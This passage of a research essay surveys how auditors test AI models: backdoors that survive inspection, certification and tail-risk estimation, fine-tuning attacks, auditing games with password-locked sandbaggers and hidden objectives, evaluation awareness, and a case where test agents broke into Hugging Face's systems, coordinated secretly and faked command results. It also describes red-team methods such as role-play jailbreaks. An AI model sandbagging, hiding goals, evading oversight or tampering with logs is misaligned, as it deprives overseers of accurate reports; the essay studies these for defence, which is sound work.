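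Fine-tuning might not remove the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rewrite any neural network so that its outputs stay the same but its gradient is zero for every training objective, so further training by gradient descent leaves it unchanged. An auditor who tried to fine-tune such a network would at least notice something odd.

To defeat white-box inspection as well, Goldwasser and colleagues use much simpler models. Their main example is a network with one hidden layer, trained by a method called *random Fourier features*. The developer draws the hidden layer's weights at random and trains only the output layer on data. The dishonest company follows this method exactly, except that it draws the "random" weights from a distribution with a hidden pattern. Anyone who knows the pattern can make small changes to an input that reverse the sign of every number the hidden layer computes,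 and so reverse the decision. An auditor with all the weights and training data could not tell this network from an honest one unless she could solve lattice problems, which mathematicians believe are so hard that cryptographers base new ciphers on them. Under a different assumption, a similar construction works for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, a common type of artificial neuron.

Unlike the signature backdoor, this one uses the same secret changes for every input, so anyone who sees an application before and after the company alters it can work out the changes and use them on any other application.

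Language models have many layers, and developers train all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues call their white-box construction a proof of concept and leave open whether a pattern hidden in the starting weights would survive such training. Researchers have planted backdoors in language models that survived safety training, but their survival does not prove that nobody could detect them.

For the simple networks the proofs cover, an auditor who distrusts the developer can't certify robustness by inspecting the finished network, since one that is easy to fool on every input can look exactly like a robust one. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest checking the training instead. The developer could supply a mathematical proof that it ran the agreed procedure, and the customer could supply the random numbers. Such proofs currently take far more computing than the training itself, and they work less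 well when the customer is paying for the developer's expertise and so can't specify the procedure in advance. They also suggest leaving the classifier as it is and changing how the system uses it.

### Certifying a system with queries alone

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) shows how this can work for images. Suppose an attacker slightly alters a photograph of a dog to make a classifier mislabel it. The defended system makes many copies of the photograph, adds random noise to every pixel of each copy, classifies the noisy copies and returns the most frequent label.

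Write p_A for the probability that a noisy copy gets the most frequent label, p_B for the probability that it gets the runner-up, and σ for the strength of the noise. Cohen and colleagues prove that the system's answer stays the same for every change to the photograph smaller than

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. The proof works because a small change to the photograph moves the cloud of noisy copies only a little, so the old and new clouds mostly overlap. In the worst case, as many of the classifier's errors as possible fall where the new cloud is denser than the old. Cohen and colleagues calculate how far the cloud can move before errors placed this way would change the winning label.

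Suppose σ is 0.5 and the system has selected "dog". The auditor then classifies 300 fresh noisy copies, and all of them come out as "dog". By the 3/n rule, she can say with 95 per cent confidence that p_A is at least 0.99. p_B is then at most 0.01, and R is about 1.16. Even a radius of 1.0 covers changing one pixel value from 0 to 255, or changing 1,000 pixel values by 8 each.

She has used only queries, yet her conclusion covers every small change to the photograph, including those no attacker has thought of. It also holds for any classifier, even one with a backdoor. This is possible because the system bases its answer on an average over the noise. Random tests measure averages well, and the noise ensures that this average changes only gradually as the photograph changes. The designer has in effect built in the continuity that ordinary software lacks, which was what troubled Littlewood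 and Strigini.

Stronger noise allows a larger certified radius but lowers accuracy, because it makes the pictures harder to recognise. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the system gave a correct answer with a certified radius of 0.5 for 49 per cent of the pictures, and with a radius of 3.0 for 12 per cent. Accuracy on unaltered photographs fell from 67 per cent at the noise level used for the smaller radius to 44 per cent at the level used for the larger one.

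The certificate covers the system with the noise, not the classifier alone, and only for changes smaller than R. Cohen and colleagues prove that nobody can certify a larger radius from these probabilities alone. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a similar defence against backdoors and note that a dishonest developer who knows the noise level can design a backdoor that needs a larger change.

This method is hard to extend to chatbots because the proof requires inputs made of numbers that can change by small amounts, and a message consists of whole tokens. A developer could delete or replace words at random instead of adding noise, and try to certify that a filter will still recognise a dangerous request after an attacker has changed, say, three words. But while someone attacking an image classifier has to keep the picture looking the same, a jailbreak doesn't have to stay close to any request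 the filter recognises. An attacker can put the whole message into a cipher, translate it or spread it over ten turns. Adding a single "not" can also reverse the meaning of a request, so messages that differ by one word may need different replies. Random deletions would garble many honest requests, and taking a vote over hundreds of altered copies would multiply the computation needed for every answer.

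### Estimating how rare a harmful reply is

An auditor who can't get a guarantee may still be able to measure rare failures without waiting for them to happen. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues study failures caused by the randomness in a model's replies. They sent 313 harmful requests, none of which used a jailbreak, to five openly available models that had been through safety training. They first collected one reply to each request, with the models always choosing the most probable token. They then collected 10,000 replies to each request while the models sampled tokens at random, as chatbots usually do. The table shows the share of requests that produced at least one harmful reply.

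| Model | Single reply | 10,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

An auditor who sent each request once would have rated most of these models nearly perfect, even though p(x) was above zero for many of the requests.

The right-hand column depends heavily on the grader, another language model. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, it would report at least one failure for 63 per cent of requests even if the tested model never failed. The low figure for Olmo suggests that the grader makes fewer mistakes than this, at least on Olmo's replies, so grading errors alone probably don't explain the results for Llama and Qwen.

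Collecting 10,000 replies to every request is expensive. Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with *importance sampling*, an old statistical method for rare events. They alter the model's activations to create an unsafe version that gives harmful replies much more often, sample from that version, and correct for the difference. If q(y) is the probability that the unsafe version writes reply y, p(y) is the probability that the original model writes it, and h(y) is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for a safe one, the estimate is

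average of h(y) · p(y)/q(y) over the sampled replies

If the unsafe version is 100 times as likely as the original to write a harmful reply, that reply counts as one hundredth of a failure. With 500 samples, the method can estimate failure probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. At that rate, ordinary sampling would need 10,000 replies on average to produce a single failure. Overall, the method matched the results of ordinary sampling with a tenth to a twentieth as many replies.

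The correction is exact only on average. If the original model can fail in a way that the unsafe version rarely does, a few hundred samples will probably miss it, and the estimate will be too low. To reduce this risk, Angell and colleagues keep the unsafe version close to the original, for example by letting it write only the opening of a reply, which the original model then finishes.

They could not have done this through the interface, because altering activations requires the weights. They mention that prompting could also produce an unsafe version, which would not require the weights. An auditor using prompting would still need grey-box access to get the probability that the original model gives to each reply. Deeper access therefore makes this measurement less work, though ordinary sampling can in principle give the same number.

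Each estimate applies to one exact wording. Angell and colleagues found that even harmless rewording could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. To predict the risk from requests they had not tried, they used extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. They report accurate predictions of both the average and the worst harm on those requests. Jones and colleagues had made similar forecasts in 2025, but used hand-made substitutes for the risk of each request, while Angell and colleagues could estimate that risk directly.

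"Worst" here means the worst among further requests of the same kind. The forecast extends a curve fitted to the riskiest requests in the sample and assumes that future requests lie on the same curve. If a secret phrase makes the model give the recipe every time, but nothing in the sample resembles that phrase, the forecast will be the same as if the phrase didn't exist.

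## Whether deeper access finds what interface tests miss

Even if an auditor cannot guess a secret phrase, access to the model's weights may help her find the harmful ability that the phrase unlocks. Since Casper and colleagues argued for deeper access in 2024, researchers have compared different kinds of access on the same models.

### Changing the model instead of the prompt

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compared attacks that change a model's input with attacks that change the model itself. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an openly available model with 8 billion weights, and tried to remove its knowledge of hazardous biology by *unlearning*, which is further training meant to make a model forget a subject. They saved eight versions of the model from each of eight unlearning methods and added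 one that another research group had published, for a total of 65 models.

A multiple-choice test on hazardous biology measured what each model still knew. Guessing scores about 25 per cent, and the original model scored 70 per cent. An attack succeeded if it raised a model's score. Each attack had to work for any question, so that a higher score would show recovered knowledge rather than a trick that forced particular answers.

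Five of the attacks changed the prompt. Two of these used gradients to choose the added text, one used the model's token probabilities, one had a language model rewrite the prompt repeatedly, and one used a prompt written by a person. The other six tampered with the model. Two of them disturbed its internal numbers as it processed the question, one deleted some of its weights, one fine-tuned it on unrelated text from Wikipedia, and two fine-tuned it on biology papers. The table shows test scores for the most successful version from each unlearning method.

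| Unlearning method | No attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| GradDiff | 25% | 27% | 67% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| RMU + LAT | 32% | 39% | 64% |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% |

Representation rerouting did best at removing the knowledge while keeping the model useful. An auditor who tried only prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was almost gone, since the best prompt raised the score by only two points. Tampering brought back 40 of the 44 points that unlearning had removed. Only TAR resisted tampering, but the TAR models often produced text that wasn't fluent.

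Fine-tuning on biology papers might have retaught the models the subject instead of uncovering what they already knew. This is unlikely, because a model could hardly relearn the subject from so little training. No fine-tuning attack used more than 128 examples or 16 weight updates, and for six of the eight methods a single update raised the score by more than 25 points.

The input attacks in this comparison were stronger than those available to an auditor with only an interface. She could not have run the two gradient attacks on these models directly, and the attack that used token probabilities requires grey-box access. Her disadvantage against someone who can fine-tune the model is therefore probably larger than the table suggests. However, the advantage of deeper access in this experiment came from changing the model, and the results give no reason to think that gradients help much in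 writing prompts. Nasr and colleagues also found gradient attacks on language models unreliable.

### Why fine-tuning gives a cautious estimate

If attackers can fine-tune a model, these results measure the danger directly. For a closed model, the auditor wants to know what attackers could achieve with prompts she hasn't thought of. Che and colleagues suggest using fine-tuning as a stand-in for those prompts. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of the two attacks that fine-tuned the model on biology papers raised the score at least as much as the best of the five input attacks.

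The UK AI Security Institute then supplied new attacks, which most of the research team had not seen. Fine-tuning did at least as well as these on 60 of the 65 models, so an auditor who used the fine-tuning result as an upper limit would usually have been right. But the limit failed more often against the new attacks than against the original set.

This limit is unproven. Unlike the set A in the earlier argument about activations, fine-tuning for 16 steps and then asking ordinary questions doesn't cover every effect a prompt can have. The fine-tuning search is also limited and may stop before it reaches the most harmful version of the model. The 64 successes are an observed pattern that a new kind of prompt could break.

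The evidence is also narrower than the number 65 suggests. Eight versions from one training run have a lot in common, and every model in the study was made from the same 8-billion-parameter model. Che and colleagues acknowledge that other models may behave differently.

Che and colleagues compare their approach with building design, where engineers test a structure under loads greater than it will ever carry. Littlewood and Strigini had objected that software often has no single kind of stress to increase. Che and colleagues have a partial answer. Three patterns accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in how well the 11 attacks worked on the 65 models, so a model that resisted one attack tended to resist similar ones. The success of milder tampering, such as deleting weights or fine-tuning on Wikipedia, also correlated with the success of input attacks. Adding tampering results to a statistical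 forecast of the worst input attack improved the correlation between forecast and outcome from 0.77 to 0.83, a useful but modest gain.

An estimate can also be too cautious to help. For representation rerouting, the score after fine-tuning was far higher than any score from prompts, and nearly every method failed in the same way. A regulator choosing between two closed models would learn little from a test that both fail. The regulator would learn much more from a pass, but no method that kept the model useful passed.

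The same team ran a smaller experiment on jailbreaks, with nine versions of the Llama model. Eight had been trained to refuse harmful requests more reliably, and fine-tuning again tended to work better than the input attacks. Nine models were too few to show whether tampering reliably predicted which models were vulnerable to prompts. But tampering results correlated well with a private attack by the company Haize Labs, which spread its requests over several messages. That is encouraging for security audits, because none of the tampering attacks used more than one message.

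### Games with planted flaws

Researchers can also compare tools through an *auditing game*, in which one team plants a flaw in a model and another tries to find it without being told what it is. In a game that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025, the model had learned to pursue high scores in ways its developers did not intend, and to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams discovered the hidden objective. People can therefore find a concealed flaw, but one model and four teams are too few to show how much any particular kind of access contributed.

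The UK AI Security Institute made its auditing game harder by including innocent models that looked suspicious. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) used this game to study *sandbagging*, in which a model hides what it can do. If an auditor tests whether a chatbot could help make a nerve agent, a model that pretends not to know the chemistry will pass.

The red team prepared five models, including two sandbaggers code-named Cedar and Oak. Cedar imitated a much weaker model on many tasks unless the prompt began with a secret password. Oak hid only its skill at solving hacking puzzles, and its password was the number of spaces used to indent the description of its tools. The other three models did not sandbag. The red team trained one to overuse double negatives, trained another to switch languages while reasoning, and made the third by padding a small model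 with layers that did nothing.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 hours of work to identify the sandbaggers. It could question the models, read transcripts and use deception probes on their activations, but it could not train the models or use gradients. It classified one of the five correctly. It suspected all three innocent models and recommended deploying only Cedar.

In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 hours and could fine-tune the models on up to 16 correct answers to each kind of test question. Cedar's scores jumped after training on a single answer, and the team raised its estimated probability that Cedar was sandbagging from 25 to 96 per cent. It also became less suspicious of one innocent model. But it lowered its estimate for Oak, which it had correctly suspected, and ended with two of the five models classified correctly, slightly fewer than the 2.5 expected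 from random guessing.

The blue team's score understates how well fine-tuning worked, because the team ran out of time before it could train Oak on a hacking puzzle. Taylor and colleagues later found that training on a single correct example of the relevant task restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. Training on other tasks did not work, so an auditor would need a correct example of the relevant task, which may be hard to get for a dangerous subject.

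Training also improved some of the models that weren't sandbagging, so improvement was not a reliable sign that a model had been hiding an ability. This may not matter to an auditor assessing danger. If training on one example makes the model write correct instructions, she knows it has the ability, whether or not it was hiding it. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend this kind of training for removing possible sandbagging, but regard detecting it as an unsolved problem.

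Probes did better than reading transcripts, but the blue team didn't trust them enough to rely on them. The probes correctly flagged one sandbagger across many tasks, but they also flagged non-sandbagging models with odd habits, such as using double negatives. The rules also favoured the probes, because the red team could train its models to defeat black-box detection but was not allowed to train them against white-box detectors, a restriction that a dishonest developer would not face.

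Taylor and colleagues had a single blue team and ten models, including five from a practice game, so they offer no error rates. They also warn that it may be easier to draw out the abilities of password-locked models than those of a model that hides its abilities for its own reasons.

### When reading the internals didn't help

Human auditing games are hard to repeat because the players know the answer afterwards. Sheshadri and colleagues, several of whom work at Anthropic, replaced the human auditors with an AI agent that can play as often as needed. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, including constant flattery, invented citations and a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents that described the model as behaving that way. They also used two methods to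 train the models not to confess, which made 56 models in all.

The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model and then made ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated this 16 times for each combination of model and tools. With ordinary chat, the agent succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time.

The three best tools were all black-box. In *text completion*, the agent gives the model raw text to continue, without marking it as a conversation. In *user sampling*, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. In *prefilling*, the agent writes the opening words of the model's reply and the model continues from there. Used one prompt at a time, these tools were no better than chat. When a second language model wrote many varied prompts for each tool, the agent won 58.0 per cent of the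 time with text completion, 53.2 per cent with user sampling and 51.6 per cent with prefilling.

The white-box tools did worse. They included *sparse autoencoders*, which split activations into features that people can try to label, and *activation oracles*, language models trained to describe another model's activations in words. On the models easiest to audit, the white-box tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models with stronger training against confession, they lowered it by three to four points. *Honesty steering*, which alters the activations to make a model more truthful, reduced the overall success rate to 22.3 per cent, partly because the altered models confessed to faults they didn't have.

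Two of the planted behaviours show that the usefulness of white-box tools depends on the flaw. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific laws. On one version, the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts with chat, 8 with sparse autoencoders and 14 with activation oracles, though two of the black-box tools reached 15. Other models gave researchers from Anthropic nothing but praise and treated everyone else normally. No white-box tool helped the agent discover this. With user sampling, the models wrote messages from people who said they worked at Anthropic. This clue let the agent succeed in 15 of 16 attempts on one version and 14 on another.

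These results suggest that more access doesn't always produce a better audit, because the agent may not use it well. In about two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it. In other cases, it had the evidence but failed to draw the right conclusion. For example, a sparse autoencoder pointed to the format of programming contests in a model that cheated on programming tests, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles. A more capable agent, or a person experienced with these tools, might do better with the same information.

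The black-box tools that performed best are also not available to everyone with an account. An ordinary chat window lets a person write messages, but not the start of the model's reply or text outside the conversation. An auditor would have to ask the developer for these options, but wouldn't need the weights.

*AuditBench* did not test fine-tuning. All its white-box tools read or alter activations, so its results don't contradict those of Che and colleagues or Taylor and colleagues, whose most successful methods changed the weights. The three studies give much stronger support for asking to fine-tune a model than for asking to inspect its activations. A developer can offer fine-tuning as a service without handing over the weights.

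### Whether planted flaws resemble real ones

In all these games, researchers planted the flaws, and how they planted them affects which tools find them. In *AuditBench*, text completion succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time on models that had learned the behaviour from documents. These models had been trained to produce the kind of text that would reveal it. On models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confession, the average success rate was 22.2 per cent, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two points.

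Planting a flaw may also make white-box tools look better than they are. Fine-tuning on a narrow subject tends to change a small part of the model that is easy to interpret. Sheshadri and colleagues cite experiments by Minder and others in which an AI agent that compared activations before and after fine-tuning identified the subject of the training significantly more accurately than prompt-based methods did. A flaw that developed gradually in ordinary training might leave no such mark. The auditor would also need the developer to supply a copy of the model from before the change.

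Planted flaws could just as well be harder to find than natural ones. Taylor and colleagues point out that the models in their study learned to underperform directly, so they didn't have to reason about doing so. A model that decided for itself to hide an ability might reveal the plan in its chain of thought. A planted backdoor may escape even an auditor who has all the weights, as Goldwasser and colleagues proved for some simple networks. Nobody knows which of these cases is closest to the flaws in today's leading models.

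### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness limits interface tests in a way that more queries can't fix. Suppose a model is more careful when it suspects a test. If n tests produce no harmful replies, the auditor can conclude that the probability of a harmful reply during an audit, averaged over inputs, is at most about 3/n. The probability may be higher in ordinary use, and she can't measure that difference by running more of the same tests.

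A tester could ask the model whether it thinks it is being tested, but the question itself may create the suspicion she wants to measure. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes this difficulty. Williams and colleagues avoided part of it by asking separate runs of the model about finished transcripts. Their method shows whether the model can recognise a test when asked, but not whether recognising the test affected the original reply.

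An auditor with access to a model's activations can try to suppress its recognition of tests and see how its behaviour changes. In *steering*, she finds a pattern of activations associated with being tested and adds or subtracts it while the model runs. Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, tested this method on a model they had trained to write Python code with type hints, which label the kind of data each variable holds, more often in tests than in real use. Steering made it behave in tests as it did in use. They had taken the steering pattern from the model before this training, so an auditor might not need to know what the difference in behaviour is. But type hints are harmless, and a difference that develops without deliberate training may be harder to remove.

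In Anthropic's experiment on Claude Opus 4.6, steering modestly increased some misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from the business deploying the model. It had limited effects elsewhere. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the passage of Anthropic's report that describes these results in *Claude Opus 4.6*.

This finding matters more for security than the experiment on o3's covert actions, because attackers want a model to cooperate with misuse. It suggests that an interface test of Opus 4.6 could understate how often the model would do so.

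Anthropic also offers a more reassuring explanation, that suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, because a strange request for a weapon looks suspicious whether a tester or a criminal sends it. If so, that suspicion would also protect the model in real use, and suppressing it would make the model seem easier to misuse than it is. Mowshowitz thinks it shouldn't be hard to find out which explanation is right. Researchers could replay real attempts at misuse, which the model should seldom mistake for tests, and see whether suppressing the representations still makes it more likely to comply. They would also have to suppress unrelated representations for comparison, since any interference with the activations might weaken the model's judgment.

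Steering may not remove all of a model's suspicion that it is being tested. Mowshowitz reports that in Anthropic's experiment, steering reduced how often the model voiced suspicion but had less effect on suspicion it didn't voice. The speaker in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk about the o3 experiment, similarly suggested that removing the visible reasoning about tests might not remove everything behind it. Experiments in *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* support this, because steering made a model behave more as it would in a test without making it mention tests correspondingly more often.

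An auditor with only the interface can still reduce test awareness. In the same experiments, it depended on how plausible the task was, and deleting instructions that told the model to reflect on its own situation removed it even in capable models. Replaying real conversations, as Williams and colleagues did, also helps. But without the internals, or records of real use to compare with, she can't measure how much awareness remains or how far it affects her results. By July 2026, Anthropic was routinely using internals for this purpose. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists its white-box analyses under the heading "Reliability of this assessment".

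### What records and staff can add

An auditor needs the developer's records to answer questions about what a model has already done. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they learned and how.

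The investigators could not query the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents, with raw chains of thought, and a copy of the message board the agents had used to communicate. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. The investigation therefore went ahead without black-box access to the most important model, although some earlier writers had treated such access as the minimum for any audit.

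The records showed that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. The investigators concluded from the chains of thought that the agents were mainly trying to learn how their test was scored. Questioning a fresh copy of the model would not have revealed this, because a fresh copy has no memory of the other copies' messages.

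People can also misread records if they don't know how the system worked. The agents' reasoning repeatedly referred to a program that would read their transcripts and look for cheating. As far as Wijk and colleagues could learn, OpenAI had never run such a program. The investigators also thought one word in the messages was the name of a project phase, until they learned on their third visit that it was an agent's name.

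Whoever selects the records affects what an auditor can conclude from them. OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts, chosen because they contained signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out that the data was incomplete, OpenAI provided 1,196 more broadly chosen transcripts, some of which were in the first set. The investigators then checked the coverage themselves by picking 100 messages at random from the board and looking in the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They estimate that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board.

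The agents had also tampered with some of the evidence. At least 96 transcripts contained faked results, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. The fakes the investigators found were small, obvious experiments, but they could not rule out subtler ones. An auditor who relies on logs has to consider whether the model she is investigating could have changed them.

The three investigators could not read 1,300 transcripts in six days, since many ran to millions of tokens, so they gave most of the analysis to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 worth of computing credit from OpenAI. The agents produced well over a thousand pages, and the investigators could check only part of that output. One agent overlooked a large amount of data while drafting a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Mother Jones reported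 that Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' outputs were "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident, accounting for about 5 per cent of the agents. Wijk and colleagues noticed that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and in one case its summary did not make clear that the agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive. They saw no sign that it had lied to them, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed. They also say they could not have done the work in the time available without AI help. More access gave them more material than people could examine, so their confidence rests partly on a tool that itself needs auditing.

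Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances. The records alone could not have answered it, because they cover only the circumstances that occurred. To find out, an auditor would have to put the model in new situations and watch what it does, which requires at least an interface.

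## What red-teaming shows about models trained on human preferences

Red-teamers put models into new situations on purpose, and developers have used their results to argue that preference-based training makes models harder to attack. Readers can easily mistake that claim for a claim of security in the cryptographers' sense, which covers every attacker within stated limits. Write S(A, M) for the probability that attacker A gets a harmful reply from model M. A new model M′ is *harder to attack* than an old one if

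S(A, M′) < S(A, M) for the attackers A that somebody tried

A red team can measure how much harder a new model is to attack than an old one. If one attacker's success rate falls from 90 to 40 per cent, the new model is much harder for her to attack, but it isn't secure even against her.

### The 2022 experiment

The argument goes back to an experiment at Anthropic. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, paid 324 crowdworkers to attack chatbots and collected 38,961 attacks. They tested models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion weights, and built four types of chatbot at each size:

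- a plain language model, which saw one sample conversation so that it would behave like an assistant;
- a prompted model, which saw 14 sample conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant;
- a model with *rejection sampling*, in which the prompted model wrote 16 replies, a preference model scored them, and the worker saw only the two least harmful;
- an RLHF model, which reinforcement learning had trained to get high scores from the preference model.

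The workers did not know which chatbot they were talking to. They tried to make it say something harmful, usually over one to four turns. At each turn they saw two possible replies and marked the more harmful one, and at the end they rated their own success from 0 to 4. The preference model had learned from the workers' choices in 17,739 attacks on the largest prompted model.

Ganguli and colleagues reported that RLHF models became harder to red-team as they grew, while the other three types of model they tested showed no trend with size. Models that used rejection sampling were the hardest to attack overall, although the largest RLHF model matched them on one measure. The researchers thought the rejection sampling models often resisted attacks by being evasive. Evasiveness also makes a model less useful, since one that avoids every question about violence can't help a crime novelist.

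The prompted model did no better than the plain one. This surprised the researchers because the sample conversations had made models less toxic in their earlier tests with a fixed set of prompts. They suggest that the fixed prompts were less adversarial than people who could react to each reply.

### Which measure showed the trend

Larger RLHF models did better than smaller ones on only one of the experiment's two measures. For that measure, Ganguli and colleagues had a preference model score the chatbot's replies for harmlessness, and they kept the worst score from each conversation. The other measure, the attackers' own ratings, showed no clear trend with size for any type of chatbot.

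The difference matters because the RLHF models were trained specifically to raise such scores. Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that these models should do well on the measure by design. Suppose the preference model gives good scores to harmful advice when its tone is polite and cautious. Reinforcement learning will then make the chatbot more likely to give such advice, and the test will miss the problem because its scores contain the same error. A better score could mean that the chatbot does less harm, or that it has become better at producing answers that the preference model scores highly.

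It also matters which preference model scored the attacks, and Ganguli and colleagues don't say. Anthropic trained three, one for each size of chatbot, and trained each RLHF chatbot with the preference model of its own size. If the largest preference model scored all the attacks, only the largest RLHF chatbot had been trained with the model that scored it, which could account for part of the trend. If each preference model scored the chatbots of its own size, the comparison across sizes mixes three scales. Either possibility would weaken the evidence for the trend without proving it false.

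The attackers' ratings are also flawed, because people disagreed about what counted as success. Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers reread 1,000 conversations, half with the largest prompted model and half with the largest RLHF model. Agreement between the reviewers and the original attacker was 0.32, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. It rose to 0.49 when they reduced the ratings to success or failure. Ratings this noisy could hide a real trend. The two measures were also correlated, so the preference model's scores weren't meaningless. The experiment is moderate evidence that RLHF made large models harder for these workers to attack, but weaker than its summary suggests.

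*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) explains that developers can't check a preference model against a perfect measure of what people want, because none exists. Instead, they usually train a chatbot with the preference model and ask people to judge the result. Training and evaluation then share their errors. If people approve of a convincing falsehood, the preference model learns to reward it, and the evaluators approve of it again. Casper, Davies and colleagues consider it a fundamental problem for RLHF that people can't reliably judge work on hard tasks, and another that a model's output can mislead them.

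Both difficulties affect red-teaming. Some of Anthropic's red-team workers asked the model for instructions to build a bomb or make methamphetamine, and Ganguli and colleagues weren't sure that these workers could tell good instructions from bad ones. Testing a model on nerve agents would require chemists to grade its replies.

### Who attacked, and how

About 50 of the workers made roughly 80 per cent of the attacks, so a few unusual people could have distorted the results. The main results held when Ganguli and colleagues used a statistical model that accounted for each worker's skill and for how harmful each attack was meant to be.

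That check makes the comparison between the chatbots fairer, but it can't make up for attacks that nobody tried. Most of the workers came from a platform where Anthropic paid them for each set of five conversations, which rewarded speed. Some workers reused a template, asking for an insulting term for one group after another. Nobody asked a chatbot to write malicious code, although the models' training data included code.

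Anthropic's own staff found a type of attack that was missing from the workers' data. They asked the RLHF model to play a malevolent character, for instance by entering "4chan mode", named after a web forum known for offensive posts, and the model gave offensive replies. Ganguli and colleagues explain that the attack exploits the model's helpfulness, which the preference-based training that taught it to refuse was also meant to increase.

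The workers' attacks were also similar to those covered in training, because the preference model had learned from attacks by the same pool of people using the same interface. An RLHF model could have become resistant to their usual methods without becoming resistant to others. Ganguli and colleagues point out that even against those methods, many replies from the RLHF and rejection-sampling models were harmful.

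### When the model grows and the attackers don't

The largest chatbot in the 2022 experiment was almost 20 times the size of the smallest, while the attackers came from one group of people. If a more capable model is harder for a given person to trick, that person's success rate will fall as models become more capable, whether or not safety training improves.

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) used language models as both attackers and targets. They fine-tuned 22 openly available models to remove their refusals, so that the models would agree to attack. They then ran four methods that imitate human red-teamers, for example by role-playing or by leading a conversation gradually towards a harmful request. They tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs, covering 29 targets, on 50 harmful behaviours, with up to 25 attempts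 at each behaviour.

They measured each model's general ability by its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Better models made better attackers. They were also harder to break, and success fell sharply once the target's score passed the attacker's. To describe the pattern, Panfilov and colleagues converted percentages to a scale without upper or lower limits, using logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). If a is the attacker's exam score and t the target's, the capability gap is

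δ = logit(a) − logit(t)

and the median relation across the targets was

logit(attack success rate) = 1.73 · δ − 0.79

Panfilov and colleagues used this relation to forecast how a human red-teamer would do against future models, assuming that she would score 89.8 per cent on the exam. Putting several targets into the formula gives:

| Target's exam score | Forecast success rate of the same attacker |
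|---|---|
| 70% | 82% |
| 89.8% | 31% |
| 95% | 11% |
| 98% | 2% |

The attacker's skill is the same in every row. A developer who hired her each year would see her success rate collapse and might credit its safety training. But an attacker who improved as fast as the models would keep succeeding at about the same rate. A model can also become less resistant without any change to its weights, because somebody releases a better model for attackers to use. The Google DeepMind experiment fits this pattern, since a stronger attacking model broke a defence that had a perfect score against weaker ones.

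The capability gap probably explains only a little of the 2022 result. All of Anthropic's chatbots were far less capable than the people attacking them, and on this curve attackers do well against any much weaker target. The plain models grew by the same amount without becoming harder to attack, so size alone was not enough. It may, however, have helped the RLHF models make better use of their training. The gap matters more for interpreting results from recent models, which match or exceed people on many exams.

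Panfilov and colleagues also found evidence that training can make a model harder to attack than its ability would suggest. Four early Llama models, three from the Llama 2 family and one from Llama 3, were far harder to attack than the trend predicted. Llama 2 models are known for also refusing harmless requests, while the Llama 3 model appears to have been trained on attacks. Later Llama models fit the general trend. Some of Llama 2's resistance may have come from being unhelpful, as with rejection sampling in 2022.

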